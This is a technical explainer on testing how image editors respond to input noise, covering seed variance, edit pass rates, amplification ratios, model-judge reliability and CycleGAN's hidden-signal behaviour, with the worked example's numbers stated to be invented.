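Several recent papers report how much their results vary between seeds, usually to show that a new method did not win by luck. *ChordEdit* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that changes a picture in one large step, with an optional refinement. Across 20 seeds on PIE-Bench, a set of 700 editing cases, its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.07% for PSNR outside the edited area and 0.20% for the CLIP score of the edited area. Jiang and colleagues used eleven seeds to test an editor that makes one step and then corrects its length. Their average PSNR was 23.58 dB with a standard deviation of 0.084, and their average LPIPS was 0.112 with a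 standard deviation of 0.0014. *DecFlowEdit* (2026) reports that the differences between five runs on PIE-Bench were small compared with the method's gains.

Current editors' scores vary more between seeds on more exacting tasks. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) compares two editors with four seeds on the same 94 cases. FireRed-Edit scored between 22.18 and 24.12, and FLUX.2-dev between 16.50 and 19.79. FireRed-Edit scored higher with every seed, but its lead ranged from 4.3 to 7.4 points.

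| Editor | Seeds | Measure | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChordEdit | 20 | PSNR | 0.07% |
| ChordEdit | 20 | CLIP, edited area | 0.20% |
| Jiang and colleagues' editor | 11 | PSNR | 0.36% |
| Jiang and colleagues' editor | 11 | LPIPS | 1.25% |
| FireRed-Edit | 4 | task score | 3.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 4 | task score | 8.2% |

These percentages depend heavily on the measure. PSNR is logarithmic, so its 0.36% corresponds to about 1.9% in mean squared error.

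The PIE-Bench figures appear to be averages over hundreds of pictures, which can stay stable even when individual edits vary a great deal. *VisualPrompter* (2025), a study of text-to-image generation, attributes its own stable scores partly to averaging over more than a thousand prompts. Jiang and colleagues measured preservation on 556 pictures with a usable background. If the seed affected each picture independently, a standard deviation of 0.084 dB in the average would imply about 2 dB for a single picture (0.084 × √556). If the seed moved all the pictures up or down together, the figure for a single picture would be close to 0.084 dB. The true figure is probably in between, so a noise test on one photograph needs a baseline from editing that same photograph with different seeds.

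Jiang and colleagues' results also show that relying on a default seed can be misleading. Seed 42, which they used for their main results, had the best value of the eleven seeds tested on all four preservation measures and the lowest CLIP score. Its PSNR was 0.17 dB above the average of the other ten. Their comparison with ChordEdit still holds, since even their worst seed beat it by 0.8 dB. But a noise effect of 0.1 or 0.2 dB, measured only against seed 42's clean result, could easily be an artefact of the seed.

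Results can differ much more between laboratories than between seeds. Li, Moebel and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking One-Step Image Editing through ChordEdit*, reran ChordEdit with its developers' code and default settings. The CLIP score for the edited area fell from the published 22.96 to 22.16, a drop of 0.80 points, while the reported seed variation is only about 0.05. Li and colleagues list implementation details, seeds, library versions and the type of graphics processor as possible causes. The processor is probably not the main cause, because Jiang and colleagues used other processors and reported a PSNR of 22.63 dB for the same method, close to the 22.64 that Li and colleagues measured, while the original paper reports 22.20. A tester should produce the clean and noisy edits on the same system rather than compare new noisy edits with somebody else's published clean results.

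### How often the same edit succeeds

Users care whether an edit worked, and this can also change from run to run. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each editor attempts each of 100 tasks ten times. Five people judge each output without knowing which model made it, and the majority decides whether it passes. *Hype Edit 1 Benchmark* (Allen, 2026) gives the results for seven models. The table adds the minimum number of tasks that each model must have passed on some attempts and failed on others, calculated from the two published rates.

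| Model | Attempts that passed | Tasks with at least one pass | Tasks with mixed results, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| riverflow-2-b1 | 82.7% | 93% | 12 |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | 63.8% | 87% | 26 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | 61.2% | 77% | 18 |
| flux-2-max | 45.7% | 75% | 33 |
| qwen-image-edit-2511 | 45.4% | 66% | 23 |
| seedream-4.0 | 35.6% | 72% | 41 |
| seedream-4.5 | 34.4% | 77% | 48 |

The benchmark's publisher, Sourceful, ranks its own model, riverflow-2-b1, first by almost 19 percentage points. Blind judging makes favouritism in the ratings less likely, but the company also chose the tasks, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The more relevant result here is that seedream-4.5 both succeeded and failed on at least 48 of the 100 tasks when given exactly the same picture and instruction.

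Allen's "hype gap" shows how misleading one attempt can be. It is the share of tasks with at least one pass minus the pass rate on the first attempt. The published gaps are whole numbers, which suggests that they use only the first of the ten attempts. If so, subtracting each gap from the share of tasks with at least one pass gives a first-attempt pass rate of 50% for flux-2-max and 41% for qwen-image-edit-2511. Their pass rates over all ten attempts are nearly equal.

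HYPE-EDIT-1 shows how large a noise test of edit success would have to be, although it adds no noise to its own pictures. If an edit succeeds half the time, the clean picture's edit will pass and the noisy one's will fail in a quarter of single comparisons, even when the noise has no effect. To detect a drop in the pass rate from 60% to 50% at the usual significance level and power, a tester would need about 390 independent attempts each on clean and noisy pictures. Replacing the human judges with a model would save work but add another source of error, because the benchmark's automatic judge matches the human majority only about 80% of the time and tends to be stricter.

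## Measuring how much the edited image changed

A paired test measures how much the output changes, and the tester can also check whether each edited image shows what the instruction asked for. Either result can get worse while the other stays the same, so a noise test needs both.

### Output change and edit success

Suppose an editor is told to add a table to a photograph of a living room, and it adds a round table to the clean picture and a square one to the noisy copy. Both edits succeeded, but the results are far apart by any pixel measure. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Towards Scalable Human-aligned Benchmark for Text-guided Image Editing* to explain why most edits have no single correct answer. Even a description as specific as "a circular wooden tea table with three legs" doesn't determine every pixel.

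Conversely, a small edit can fail completely while the edited image barely changes. Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka (2026), in *Image-Space Rule Discovery*, asked editors to solve worksheets of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. In one task, the editor has to put a red mark where two lines cross. If an editor drew a dot with a radius of 8 pixels on the clean worksheet but left it out on the noisy one, the missing dot would affect only about 200 of a million pixels. On white paper, it would change the picture by an RMS of 2.9 levels, or a PSNR of 38.9 dB, which is less than the change from faint Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5.

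The loss of success is usually expressed as the pass rate on clean pictures minus the pass rate on noisy ones. Counting how many edits changed from pass to fail, and how many from fail to pass, is also useful. If noise makes ten edits fail and ten others pass, the pass rate stays the same although twenty results have changed.

### The right response to noise

The amplification ratio compares the size of the output change with the size of the noise:

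r₀ = RMS( G(x + n) − G(x) ) / RMS(n)

Here n is the noise the editor received, after clipping and rounding. A ratio of 2 means the output changed twice as much as the input.

The best ratio depends on the request, so lower is not always better. When the request concerns only the car, a faithful editor keeps the grain on the road, so the ratio outside the edited region should be 1. An editor that removes the grain has a ratio near 0, which would suit a request to restore an old photograph.

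However, a ratio of 1 can also come from an editor that removes all the grain and alters the road's texture by the same amount. A second comparison can distinguish the two. The tester adds the noise to the finished clean edit, which gives G(x) + n, and measures how far the noisy photograph's edit is from that:

r₁ = RMS( G(x + n) − (G(x) + n) ) / RMS(n)

| What the editor does outside the edited region | r₀ | r₁ |
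|---|---|---|
| Keeps the noise exactly | 1 | 0 |
| Removes the noise | 0 | 1 |
| Halves the noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removes the noise and makes unrelated changes of the same size | 1 | 1.41 |

The two ratios together show how much of the noise came through. Write the output change as αn + e, where e is the part that has no correlation with the noise, and let ε be the RMS of e divided by the RMS of n. Then:

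- r₀² = α² + ε²
- r₁² = (1 − α)² + ε²

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

α = (1 + r₀² − r₁²) / 2 and ε = √(r₀² − α²)

The pass-through share α is the fraction of the noise that survives in the output. The residual ratio ε measures everything else that changed because of the noise. The calculation requires G(x) + n to be unclipped, because the algebra doesn't hold after clipping.

The pass-through share, α, depends on exact alignment. If the editor shifts the picture by a single pixel, independent noise no longer lines up with itself and α drops to about 0, even though all the grain remains. *GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) aligns each edited picture with its source by matching distinctive points before comparing them. This also helps in a noise test, though resampling smooths some of the grain. An editor that works on a latent may redraw the grain in a different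 pattern, which gives a low α and a high ε although a viewer would see no difference. Comparing how much neighbouring pixels vary in each output would reveal this.

Inside the edited region, the right ratio depends on the instruction. An editor repainting a car can keep the grain of the bodywork, but an editor removing the car has to generate the road behind it, and those new pixels have no source grain to preserve. It is therefore more useful to measure edit success inside the region and use the ratios outside it.

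### Scoring the edited region separately

A distance over the whole picture mixes the two regions in proportion to their areas. If the edited region covers a fraction f of the picture, then

RMS²(whole) = f · RMS²(inside) + (1 − f) · RMS²(outside)

In GIE-Bench's 1,080 edits, most of the objects to be edited fill less than 20% of the picture. A serious change inside such a small region can have little effect on the total change measured over the whole image.

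Changes outside the region are common too. *Beyond Plausibility* describes a benchmark of 1,740 edits to charts, slides, web pages and drawings. Its pictures are rendered from source code, so every edit has an exact target and a map of the pixels that should change. The typical output changed 84 times the intended area when the edit should affect less than 0.1% of the picture, but the typical ratio was 1 for edits covering at least a quarter of it. *ExpressEdit* (2026), which presents a rival editor for facial expressions in drawings, reports that five other models added visible noise to areas that the instruction did not mention. A noise test counts a pattern added by the editor as output change only if the pattern varies with the input, because a pattern added identically to both pictures cancels out.

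Edited images can also get similar pixel scores despite containing different mistakes. In one example from *Beyond Plausibility*, outputs from FLUX.2-dev and Step1X-Edit scored almost the same on a measure of pixel accuracy. FLUX.2-dev had recoloured the right parts of a web page but in the wrong shade of purple, while Step1X-Edit had left those parts green and repainted unrelated areas.

To find the region in an ordinary photograph, Qian and colleagues had a language model name the object to be edited, a detector locate it and a segmentation model trace its outline. People then checked the result. If the instruction is to move something, the region has to include both its old and new positions. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026), a benchmark for changing text in pictures, combines the areas of the old and new text and adds a margin. A noise test should use one fixed region for all edits of the same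 photograph, because a region redrawn for every output would move with the changes that the test is meant to measure.

### Editors that do nothing

A useless editor can score well on these measures. An editor that returns its source unchanged has r₀ = 1 and r₁ = 0, the ideal result outside the edited region. If an editor instead ignores the source and generates an image from the instruction alone, r₀ is 0 everywhere and the editor appears perfectly stable.

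Real editors show milder versions of the first problem. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, OneDiffusion best preserved the area outside the edited object, with an SSIM of 0.96, but carried out only 29.8% of the instructions correctly. GPT-Image-1 carried out 85.0% correctly, with an SSIM of 0.57. Both models are from 2024 or 2025, but newer editors show the same pattern. Among the eleven editors in *Beyond Plausibility*, FLUX.1-Kontext had the highest score for preserving the picture and the second lowest for reaching the target. *SR-Edit* (2026) also found that, across 54 settings of one method, those that preserved more of the source followed the instruction less well.

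The worksheet experiment shows how much this can distort a total score. Sugiyama and colleagues scored 2,200 outputs per editor with strict automatic rules. Two of the eleven tasks require the editor to leave the worksheet unchanged. The last row of the table is a calculation that assumes an unchanged worksheet passes both.

| Editor | All eleven tasks | Nine tasks that need an edit |
|---|---|---|
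| Nano Banana Pro | 48.7% | 45.1% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B, commercial service | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B, open weights | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A program that returns the worksheet unchanged | 18.2% | 0.0% |

The program that does nothing would score higher than every editor except Nano Banana Pro. The effect is even clearer when the instruction appears only as print on the worksheet. In that setting, the FLUX service passed about 98 of 550 attempts (17.8%), and all of those passes came from the two no-edit tasks, which account for 100 of the attempts. These passes would look very stable in a noise test that included such tasks, because grain is unlikely to make an editor attempt an edit that it never attempts on clean worksheets.

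Greater sensitivity can also mean that a model relies more on what is in the picture. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UMM-JEPA*, using vision-language models that answered questions about pictures rather than editing them. When they blanked out half of the small patches that make up each picture, their model's accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points and a comparison model's fell by 2.3. They call this "not a robustness result", since their model might depend more on the visual evidence or might simply cope worse with missing pixels. When they replaced each picture with an unrelated one, their model lost 24.3 points and the other lost 20.7, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. There were only 300 questions, so the five-point difference in the first test is about 15 answers.

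The second test is easy to adapt for editors. The tester gives the editor an unrelated photograph with the same instruction and seed. If the output hardly changes, the editor is not using the source image, and a low amplification ratio is not evidence of robustness.

Another precaution is to measure sensitivity only on photographs that the editor can edit successfully when they are clean. The tester should choose these photographs using one seed and measure sensitivity with others. Otherwise, some photographs will be included only because of a lucky clean edit, and the noisy edits will look worse by chance alone.

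### How scores react to small changes

Before blaming the editor for a lower score, a tester needs to know how the score reacts to changes that hardly matter. *Beyond Plausibility* tested this by taking 110 exact target pictures, altering each one slightly and scoring it as if an editor had produced it. The benchmark gives four scores from 0 to 100:

- Fidelity measures how far the edited region has moved from the source towards the target. If q is the share of pixels in the region that match the target's colour within a tolerance, and b is the same share for the untouched source, fidelity is 100 · (q − b) / (1 − b), with negative values set to zero.
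- Preservation is the share of pixels outside the region that still match the source, averaged over four tolerances.
- Localization measures the overlap between the area that changed and the area that should have changed.
- Magnitude compares the size and direction of the colour change with those of the requested change.

An output that matches the target image exactly scores 100 on all four measures. An editor that returns the source image unchanged scores 100 for preservation and 0 on the other three.

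| Change to the exact target | Fidelity | Preservation | Localization | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blur (0.4 pixels) | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 90.1 | 98.9 | 87.2 | 99.7 |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 87.9 | 98.1 | 84.5 | 99.6 |
| Shift by a quarter of a pixel | 95.0 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 80.5 | 98.9 | 91.2 | 98.8 |
| Shift by 2 pixels | 73.4 | 98.3 | 84.5 | 97.3 |
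| Enlargement by 1% | 63.1 | 94.9 | 64.1 | 92.9 |
| Encoding and decoding | 82.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 99.5 |

Enlarging a perfect edit by 1%, which few users would notice, lowers its fidelity score by 37 points. Slight blur hardly lowers the score, partly because the metric smooths the pictures before comparing them. If input noise made an editor shift its output by one pixel, fidelity would drop by almost 20 points, but a slight softening of the output would probably not show up in the score.

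The last row uses the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, without any editing in between. Fidelity averaged 82.7, with half the pictures scoring above 91 but eight of the 110 scoring below 40. An editor that works on a similar latent can therefore lose points on some pictures no matter how well it edits. In a noise test, this loss largely cancels out if it affects the clean and noisy edits equally.

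Fidelity also falls steeply when an edit is slightly too weak. In a related test on 101 edits, an output 85% of the way from the source to the target scored 50 for fidelity and 99 for magnitude. A slightly weakened edit could therefore look like a severe failure when judged by fidelity and like no failure when judged by magnitude.

These figures come from computer graphics with sharp edges and flat colours, so results may differ for photographs. The tests also didn't include random noise. On a mid-grey area, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 moves a typical pixel by about 5 units on the benchmark's colour scale, while the strictest preservation tolerance is 2. An editor that kept the grain would therefore lose points if the tester compared its output with the clean source. The tester should compare it with the noisy source instead, and should also score G(x) + n to find out how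 much the grain alone affects each measure.

### How reliable model judges are

When an edit has no exact target, a person or a vision-language model has to decide whether it succeeded. Studies from 2026 that compare model judges with people include *MULTITEXTEDIT*, *VETO* (on protecting pictures from editing), *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (on edits that require reasoning) and *ImageEdit-R1* (on editing with several cooperating models).

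| Study | Outputs | What the judge scored | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VETO* | 300 | edit success (Gemini) | 87.0%, κ = 0.60 |
| *VETO* | 285 | edit success (Qwen) | 71.9%, κ = 0.37 |
| *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* | 200 | instruction reasoning | rank correlation 0.84 |
| *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* | 200 | visual plausibility | rank correlation 0.41 |
| *MULTITEXTEDIT* | 240 | five criteria combined | rank correlation 0.80 |
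| *ImageEdit-R1* | 100 | fulfilment of the request | correlation 0.66 |
| *ImageEdit-R1* | 100 | preservation | correlation 0.59 |
| *ImageEdit-R1* | 100 | image quality | correlation 0.43 |

Cohen's κ corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. Results vary between judges, but they do fairly well at deciding whether an editor followed the instruction and worse at rating how natural or polished the picture looks. People also disagree with each other, and in *VETO* two participants gave the same verdict on edit success 82.1% of the time on average. Gemini's 87.0% is not directly comparable, because the study measured it against the majority verdict of five people, which is steadier than one person's.

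A judge can also be consistently too generous or too strict. In *ImageEdit-R1*, the model gave an average of 3.43 out of 4 for fulfilment where people gave 2.84, and 2.26 out of 3 for preservation where people gave 2.73. In a noise test, a constant bias cancels out when the tester subtracts the noisy score from the clean one, but a bias that changes with the noise distorts the difference.

A high agreement score does not guarantee that a judge is assessing the edit. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) added cues unrelated to the quality of an edit and measured whether the judges still agreed with people. Leaving aside one borderline cue, 33 of the 34 significant changes were decreases in agreement. Cues in the edited region reduced agreement in 16 of 45 comparisons. In one test, the researchers falsely told the judges that most people had preferred the picture people had rejected, and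 all five judges then agreed less with the real preferences. When the invented majority favoured the picture people had preferred, all five agreed more.

Visible grain may be such a cue. The judge might fail a noisy picture because it looks poor, even though the car is the right red. To check, the tester can have the judge score G(x) + n, the clean edit with grain added afterwards. The edit is the same, so any drop in the pass rate from that of G(x) comes from the judge. The loss caused by the editor is the difference between the pass rates for G(x) + n and G(x + n).

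Random errors by a judge also make real drops look smaller. If a judge passes a share s of the good edits and fails a share t of the bad ones, the measured drop is (s + t − 1) times the true drop. Scoring by fixed rules has the same problem. Sugiyama and colleagues compared their automatic scoring of the worksheets with the judgments of three people on 440 outputs and found 95.5% agreement. Their figures imply that the rules passed 64 of the 77 outputs that people accepted and 7 of the 363 that people rejected. That makes s 0.83 and t 0.98, so a true drop of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.1.

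### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester edits 50 photographs, each with its own instruction, using three seeds, which gives 150 clean edits. At each of three noise strengths, the tester adds four Gaussian patterns, one at a time, to every photograph and repeats the edits, which gives 600 noisy edits per strength. The edited region covers a tenth of each photograph. The tester averages the squared distances over all pairs with the same seed before taking the square root.

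| Region | Noise received (RMS) | Distance to G(x) | Distance to G(x) + n | Amplification ratio | Pass-through share | Residual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Outside | 10.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Outside | 19.5 | 17.6 | 21.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Inside | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| Inside | 10.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
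| Inside | 19.5 | 31.0 | 35.6 | 1.59 | 0.10 | 1.59 |

In the first row, r₀ is 4.0 / 5.0 = 0.80 and r₁ is 3.0 / 5.0 = 0.60. The pass-through share is therefore (1 + 0.64 − 0.36) / 2 = 0.64. The tester set the strongest noise to a standard deviation of 20, but clipping reduced it to 19.5.

Outside the edited region, the amplification ratio changes little, from 0.80 to 0.90, but the other columns show that the editor's behaviour changes a great deal. It keeps almost two thirds of the grain when the noise is weak but less than a third when the noise is strongest, when it also alters the background in other ways by nearly as much as the noise itself. Over the whole picture, the distance with the strongest noise would be √(0.1 × 31.0² + 0.9 × 17.6²) = 19.4 levels, a ratio of 0.99, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the editor passes noise through unchanged.

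As a baseline, changing the seed changes the edited image by 6 levels outside the region and 24 inside it. The weakest noise therefore changes the image less than a new seed does, both inside and outside the region, and the strongest noise changes it more.

A model judge then decides whether each edit succeeded. It passes 81.3% of the clean edits.

| Noise received (RMS) | Clean edit with noise added afterwards | Edit of the noisy photograph | Loss of success (95% interval) |
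|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 81.0% | 80.5% | 0.5 points (−4 to 5) |
| 10.0 | 80.0% | 77.5% | 2.5 points (−3 to 8) |
| 19.5 | 76.0% | 67.0% | 9.0 points (2 to 16) |

At the strongest noise level, the pass rate is 14.3 points lower for edits of noisy images than for edits of clean ones. Of that drop, 5.3 points arise because the judge marks grainy images down, and the remaining 9.0 are due to the editor.

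To calculate the intervals, the tester draws 50 photographs at random from the original 50, allowing repeats and keeping all the edits of each photograph together, then recalculates the loss. The tester repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *Beyond Plausibility* uses a similar method, because edits of the same source tend to succeed or fail together. If the loss on individual photographs has a standard deviation of 26 points, the average over 50 has a standard error of 26 / √50 = 3.7 points, so the interval for a 9-point loss is about 2 to 16 points. Treating the 600 outputs in each group as independent would give roughly 4 to 14 points, which overstates the precision.

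The tester could report the strongest level this way: "With Gaussian noise of RMS 19.5, the output outside the edited region changed by 0.90 times the noise, and 30% of the noise passed through. Edit success fell by 9 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 16), after correcting for the judge's reaction to grain." Edit success did not clearly fall at the two weaker levels, but the intervals still include a loss of 5 points at the weakest level and 8 at the middle one.

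## Noise-sensitivity scores and results for image translation networks

The last example used invented numbers. Real ones exist for image translation networks, which are single-task editors such as CycleGAN. These networks are small and old by current standards, but researchers have used noise tests to find out how they work and have tried to make them less sensitive by adding noise during training.

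### The signal hidden in CycleGAN's maps

The experiment in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* used about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, learned to turn photographs into maps, and another, G, to turn maps back into photographs. When the researchers passed a new photograph x through F and then G, the result was nearly identical to x and even included a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The intermediate map showed that roof as plain grey, but raising the map's local contrast revealed a faint, fine texture in areas that looked flat.

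F had hidden the missing details in this texture, and the way CycleGAN is trained explains why:

1. One map fits many photographs, because a map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree.
2. The cycle loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, nevertheless penalises every detail that G fails to restore.
3. F can't simply draw the trees, because another network, the discriminator, checks whether its output looks like a real map. The discriminator never compares a generated map with the real map of the same place, so it can miss a faint pattern.
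4. If F stores the details as changes of a few levels and G learns to decode them, the cycle loss falls and the map still looks real. Training adjusts both networks together, so G becomes increasingly responsive to faint patterns.

To test this, the researchers added Gaussian noise z to the generated map and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed, averaged over 50 photographs:

V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

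V came close to its maximum with practically invisible noise, at a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 (a PSNR of about 38.6 dB). Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Coarser noise did much less damage, and V dropped to its minimum once the spatial correlation reached 2, so a test that used only coarse noise would have missed the hidden signal.

G did, however, respond in an orderly way to faint changes that F had made, even though random noise of similar strength scrambled its output. The researchers edited a tree onto a grass field in two places and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts. The code was specific to the picture, since adding one of these changes to a different map did not always produce a tree.

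### Scores for sensitivity and hidden information

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, turned this experiment into a score. Their sensitivity to noise is the mean squared change in the reconstruction when Gaussian noise n of standard deviation σ is added to the translated picture:

SN(σ) = (1/N) · Σ MSE( G(F(xᵢ) + n), G(F(xᵢ)) )

The overall score is the area under this curve from σ = 0 to σ = 0.2. Bashkirova and colleagues say that σ = 0.08 is about 10 levels out of 256, so their pixel scale must run from −1 to 1, and the strongest noise, σ = 0.2, is about 25 levels.

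A second score, reconstruction honesty, looks for hidden information without using noise. It suits translations into pictures with a fixed palette, such as segmentation maps, which give each kind of object its own colour. The tester replaces every pixel of the translated picture with the nearest palette colour, written Q below. This erases faint patterns but leaves the visible map intact. The score is the resulting increase in reconstruction error:

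RH = (1/N) · Σ { ‖G(Q(F(xᵢ))) − xᵢ‖ − ‖G(F(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖ }

Despite the name, a lower score means a more honest reconstruction. (The printed formula subtracts the paired map instead of xᵢ. This appears to be a slip, because the output of G is a photograph.)

They compared CycleGAN with two other translation networks, UNIT and MUNIT. UNIT encodes both kinds of picture into one shared latent space, and MUNIT also separates a picture's content from its style. MUNIT normally has no explicit cycle loss, so they added one. They also trained CycleGAN with two defences. The first adds noise to the translated picture before G reconstructs the source, which makes a faint code hidden in that picture unreliable. The second, the guess loss, uses an extra discriminator that is given a source and its reconstruction in random order, and trains the translation networks so that the discriminator can't identify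 the reconstruction.

The table gives results for frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, translated into segmentation maps and back, and for aerial photographs, translated into maps and back. Translation quality is the overlap between the generated map and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Game: quality | Game: honesty | Game: sensitivity | Aerial: quality | Aerial: honesty | Aerial: sensitivity |
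|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.157 | 27.4 | 447 | 0.175 | 21.8 | 251 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 0.167 | 9.2 | 94 | 0.187 | 12.3 | 222 |
| CycleGAN with guess loss | 0.169 | 11.4 | 213 | 0.184 | 7.5 | 235 |
| UNIT | 0.044 | 6.4 | 362 | 0.153 | 19.6 | 528 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 0.084 | 2.5 | 245 | 0.094 | 21.4 | 687 |

The quality scores are low throughout. In one game frame, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree but still reconstructed it perfectly from the hidden signal, which shows how little the reconstruction can depend on the visible map.

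The ranking by sensitivity depends on the data. CycleGAN is the most sensitive of the three original networks on the game frames and the least sensitive on the aerial photographs. A network's score on one set of pictures is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

Sensitivity alone is also weak evidence of a hidden signal. On the game frames, UNIT has a much better honesty score than CycleGAN but is nearly as sensitive to noise. UNIT was also highly sensitive in the opposite direction, from a segmentation map, where there is much less to hide. The honesty score is the difference between two errors, so a network that reconstructs badly even before the palette step can score well. This may explain some of the good results for UNIT and MUNIT.

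Both defences reduced sensitivity and slightly improved the maps. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because Bashkirova and colleagues often changed the weight of the cycle loss at the same time. On the game frames, the noise defence reduced sensitivity by 79%, but the cycle loss also had half or less of its original weight. In two tests where the weight stayed the same, the noise defence still reduced sensitivity, but by very different amounts. The reduction was only 12% on the aerial photographs, while sensitivity fell from 6.5 to 1.1 in a test that translated one computer-generated actor into another.

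### What the area under the curve leaves out

On the game frames, the reconstruction error rose steeply and levelled off at a noise amplitude of about 0.08. Without a hidden signal, the error should rise gradually as the noise gets stronger. The early plateau suggests that weak noise already destroys the hidden signal, leaving little for stronger noise to remove.

The overall score largely hides this pattern. If the curve levels off at 0.08, the plateau covers three fifths of the range up to 0.2, so the score mainly reflects the plateau's height. Suppose the curves for two networks rise in a straight line to the same height, one at a noise level of 0.01 and the other at 0.08. The second network can withstand eight times as much noise, but its score is only 18% lower. A report should therefore give the whole curve, or at least the noise level at which it flattens.

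The score's units are also hard to interpret. If the squared errors are on the 0–255 scale, CycleGAN's score of 447 corresponds to an RMS change of about 47 levels. The RMS of the noise over the same range is about 15 levels, so the amplification ratio would be roughly 3. With the noise defence, it would be about 1.5.

### Why the score does not carry over to instruction-based editors

The sensitivity score measures how much G's reconstruction of the source photograph changes when noise is added to the picture F generated from it, rather than to the photograph itself.

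Editors such as InstructPix2Pix and Qwen-Image-Edit have no second network trained to reverse each edit. A tester could ask for the opposite change, such as repainting a red car its original blue, but a poor reconstruction would not show that noise had destroyed a hidden code, because the editor may never have stored the missing details.

An editor that works on a latent would probably also erase a signal as fragile as CycleGAN's. Just encoding and decoding a photograph with Qwen-Image-2.0 changes it by about 5 levels, more than the 3 levels of noise that ruined CycleGAN's reconstructions. This comparison is only suggestive, because encoding error and added noise are different kinds of disturbance.

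The next score researchers used for translation networks kept this form but replaced the round trip with a single edit. It is the mean squared difference between G(x + n) and G(x).

### AMSE and ASSIM

Upadhyay and colleagues added noise to the source and compared the translated pictures directly. They define two areas under a curve, where η is the noise level:

- AMSE = ∫ MSE( G(x + η), G(x) ) dη
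- ASSIM = ∫ SSIM( G(x + η), G(x) ) dη

A robust network has a low AMSE and a high ASSIM. The tests used the clean picture and three levels of Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 26 to 77 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so even the weakest noise was clearly visible.

The published scores don't quite fit these definitions. SSIM is at most 1 and the Gaussian noise levels run from 0 to 0.3, so the area could not exceed 0.3. The reported values for Gaussian noise range from 0.31 to 0.87, which suggests they are averages over the noise levels rather than areas. The AMSE values are about 40 to 175, but a mean squared error cannot exceed 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They must be on another scale, so they are useful only for comparing networks within the study.

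The study covered street scenes, maps, building facades and brain scans. Besides CycleGAN and the two defences of Bashkirova and colleagues, it tested a new method called UGAC, which changes the cycle loss. For every pixel, the UGAC networks predict a scale α and a shape β as well as a colour, and the loss for a reconstruction error e is

(|e| / α)^β − log(β / α) + log Γ(1/β)

A large α reduces the penalty for an error, but the second term adds a penalty for high predicted uncertainty. The networks can therefore treat some pixels as unpredictable. Training may also reward hiding information less, since failing to restore the colour of a roof no longer carries the full penalty. The study did not test that explanation.

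The table shows how much lower each method's AMSE was than CycleGAN's, averaged over the four sets of pictures.

| Method | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN with guess loss | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| CycleGAN with noise | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| UGAC | 31% | 44% | 38% |

The noise defence uses only Gaussian noise, and during training it adds that noise to the translated picture. Even so, it reduced sensitivity to noise in the source, and it helped at least as much with the other two kinds of noise as with Gaussian noise. (Part of the uniform-noise result reflects the brightening described earlier.)

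UGAC did best, even though it was trained without noisy images. Its translations also remained more accurate, so its stability did not come from ignoring the source. On street scenes with Gaussian noise, a measure of overlap with the correct segmentation fell from about 0.24 for both models to about 0.20 for UGAC and 0.05 for CycleGAN.

The study also tested translation methods that have no cycle loss, so their training does not reward hiding a signal in this way. One of them, CUT, instead compares matching patches of the source and the output. With Gaussian noise, CUT had a lower AMSE than CycleGAN on street scenes (108 against 121) but a higher one on maps (119 against 107). The cycle loss is therefore only one of several possible causes of noise sensitivity, and an editor trained without one still needs testing.

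### What training with noise buys

Adding noise to the training pictures is the simplest way to prepare a network for noisy input. How well this works depends on how strong the noise is, where it is added, and whether users will mostly supply noisy or clean pictures.

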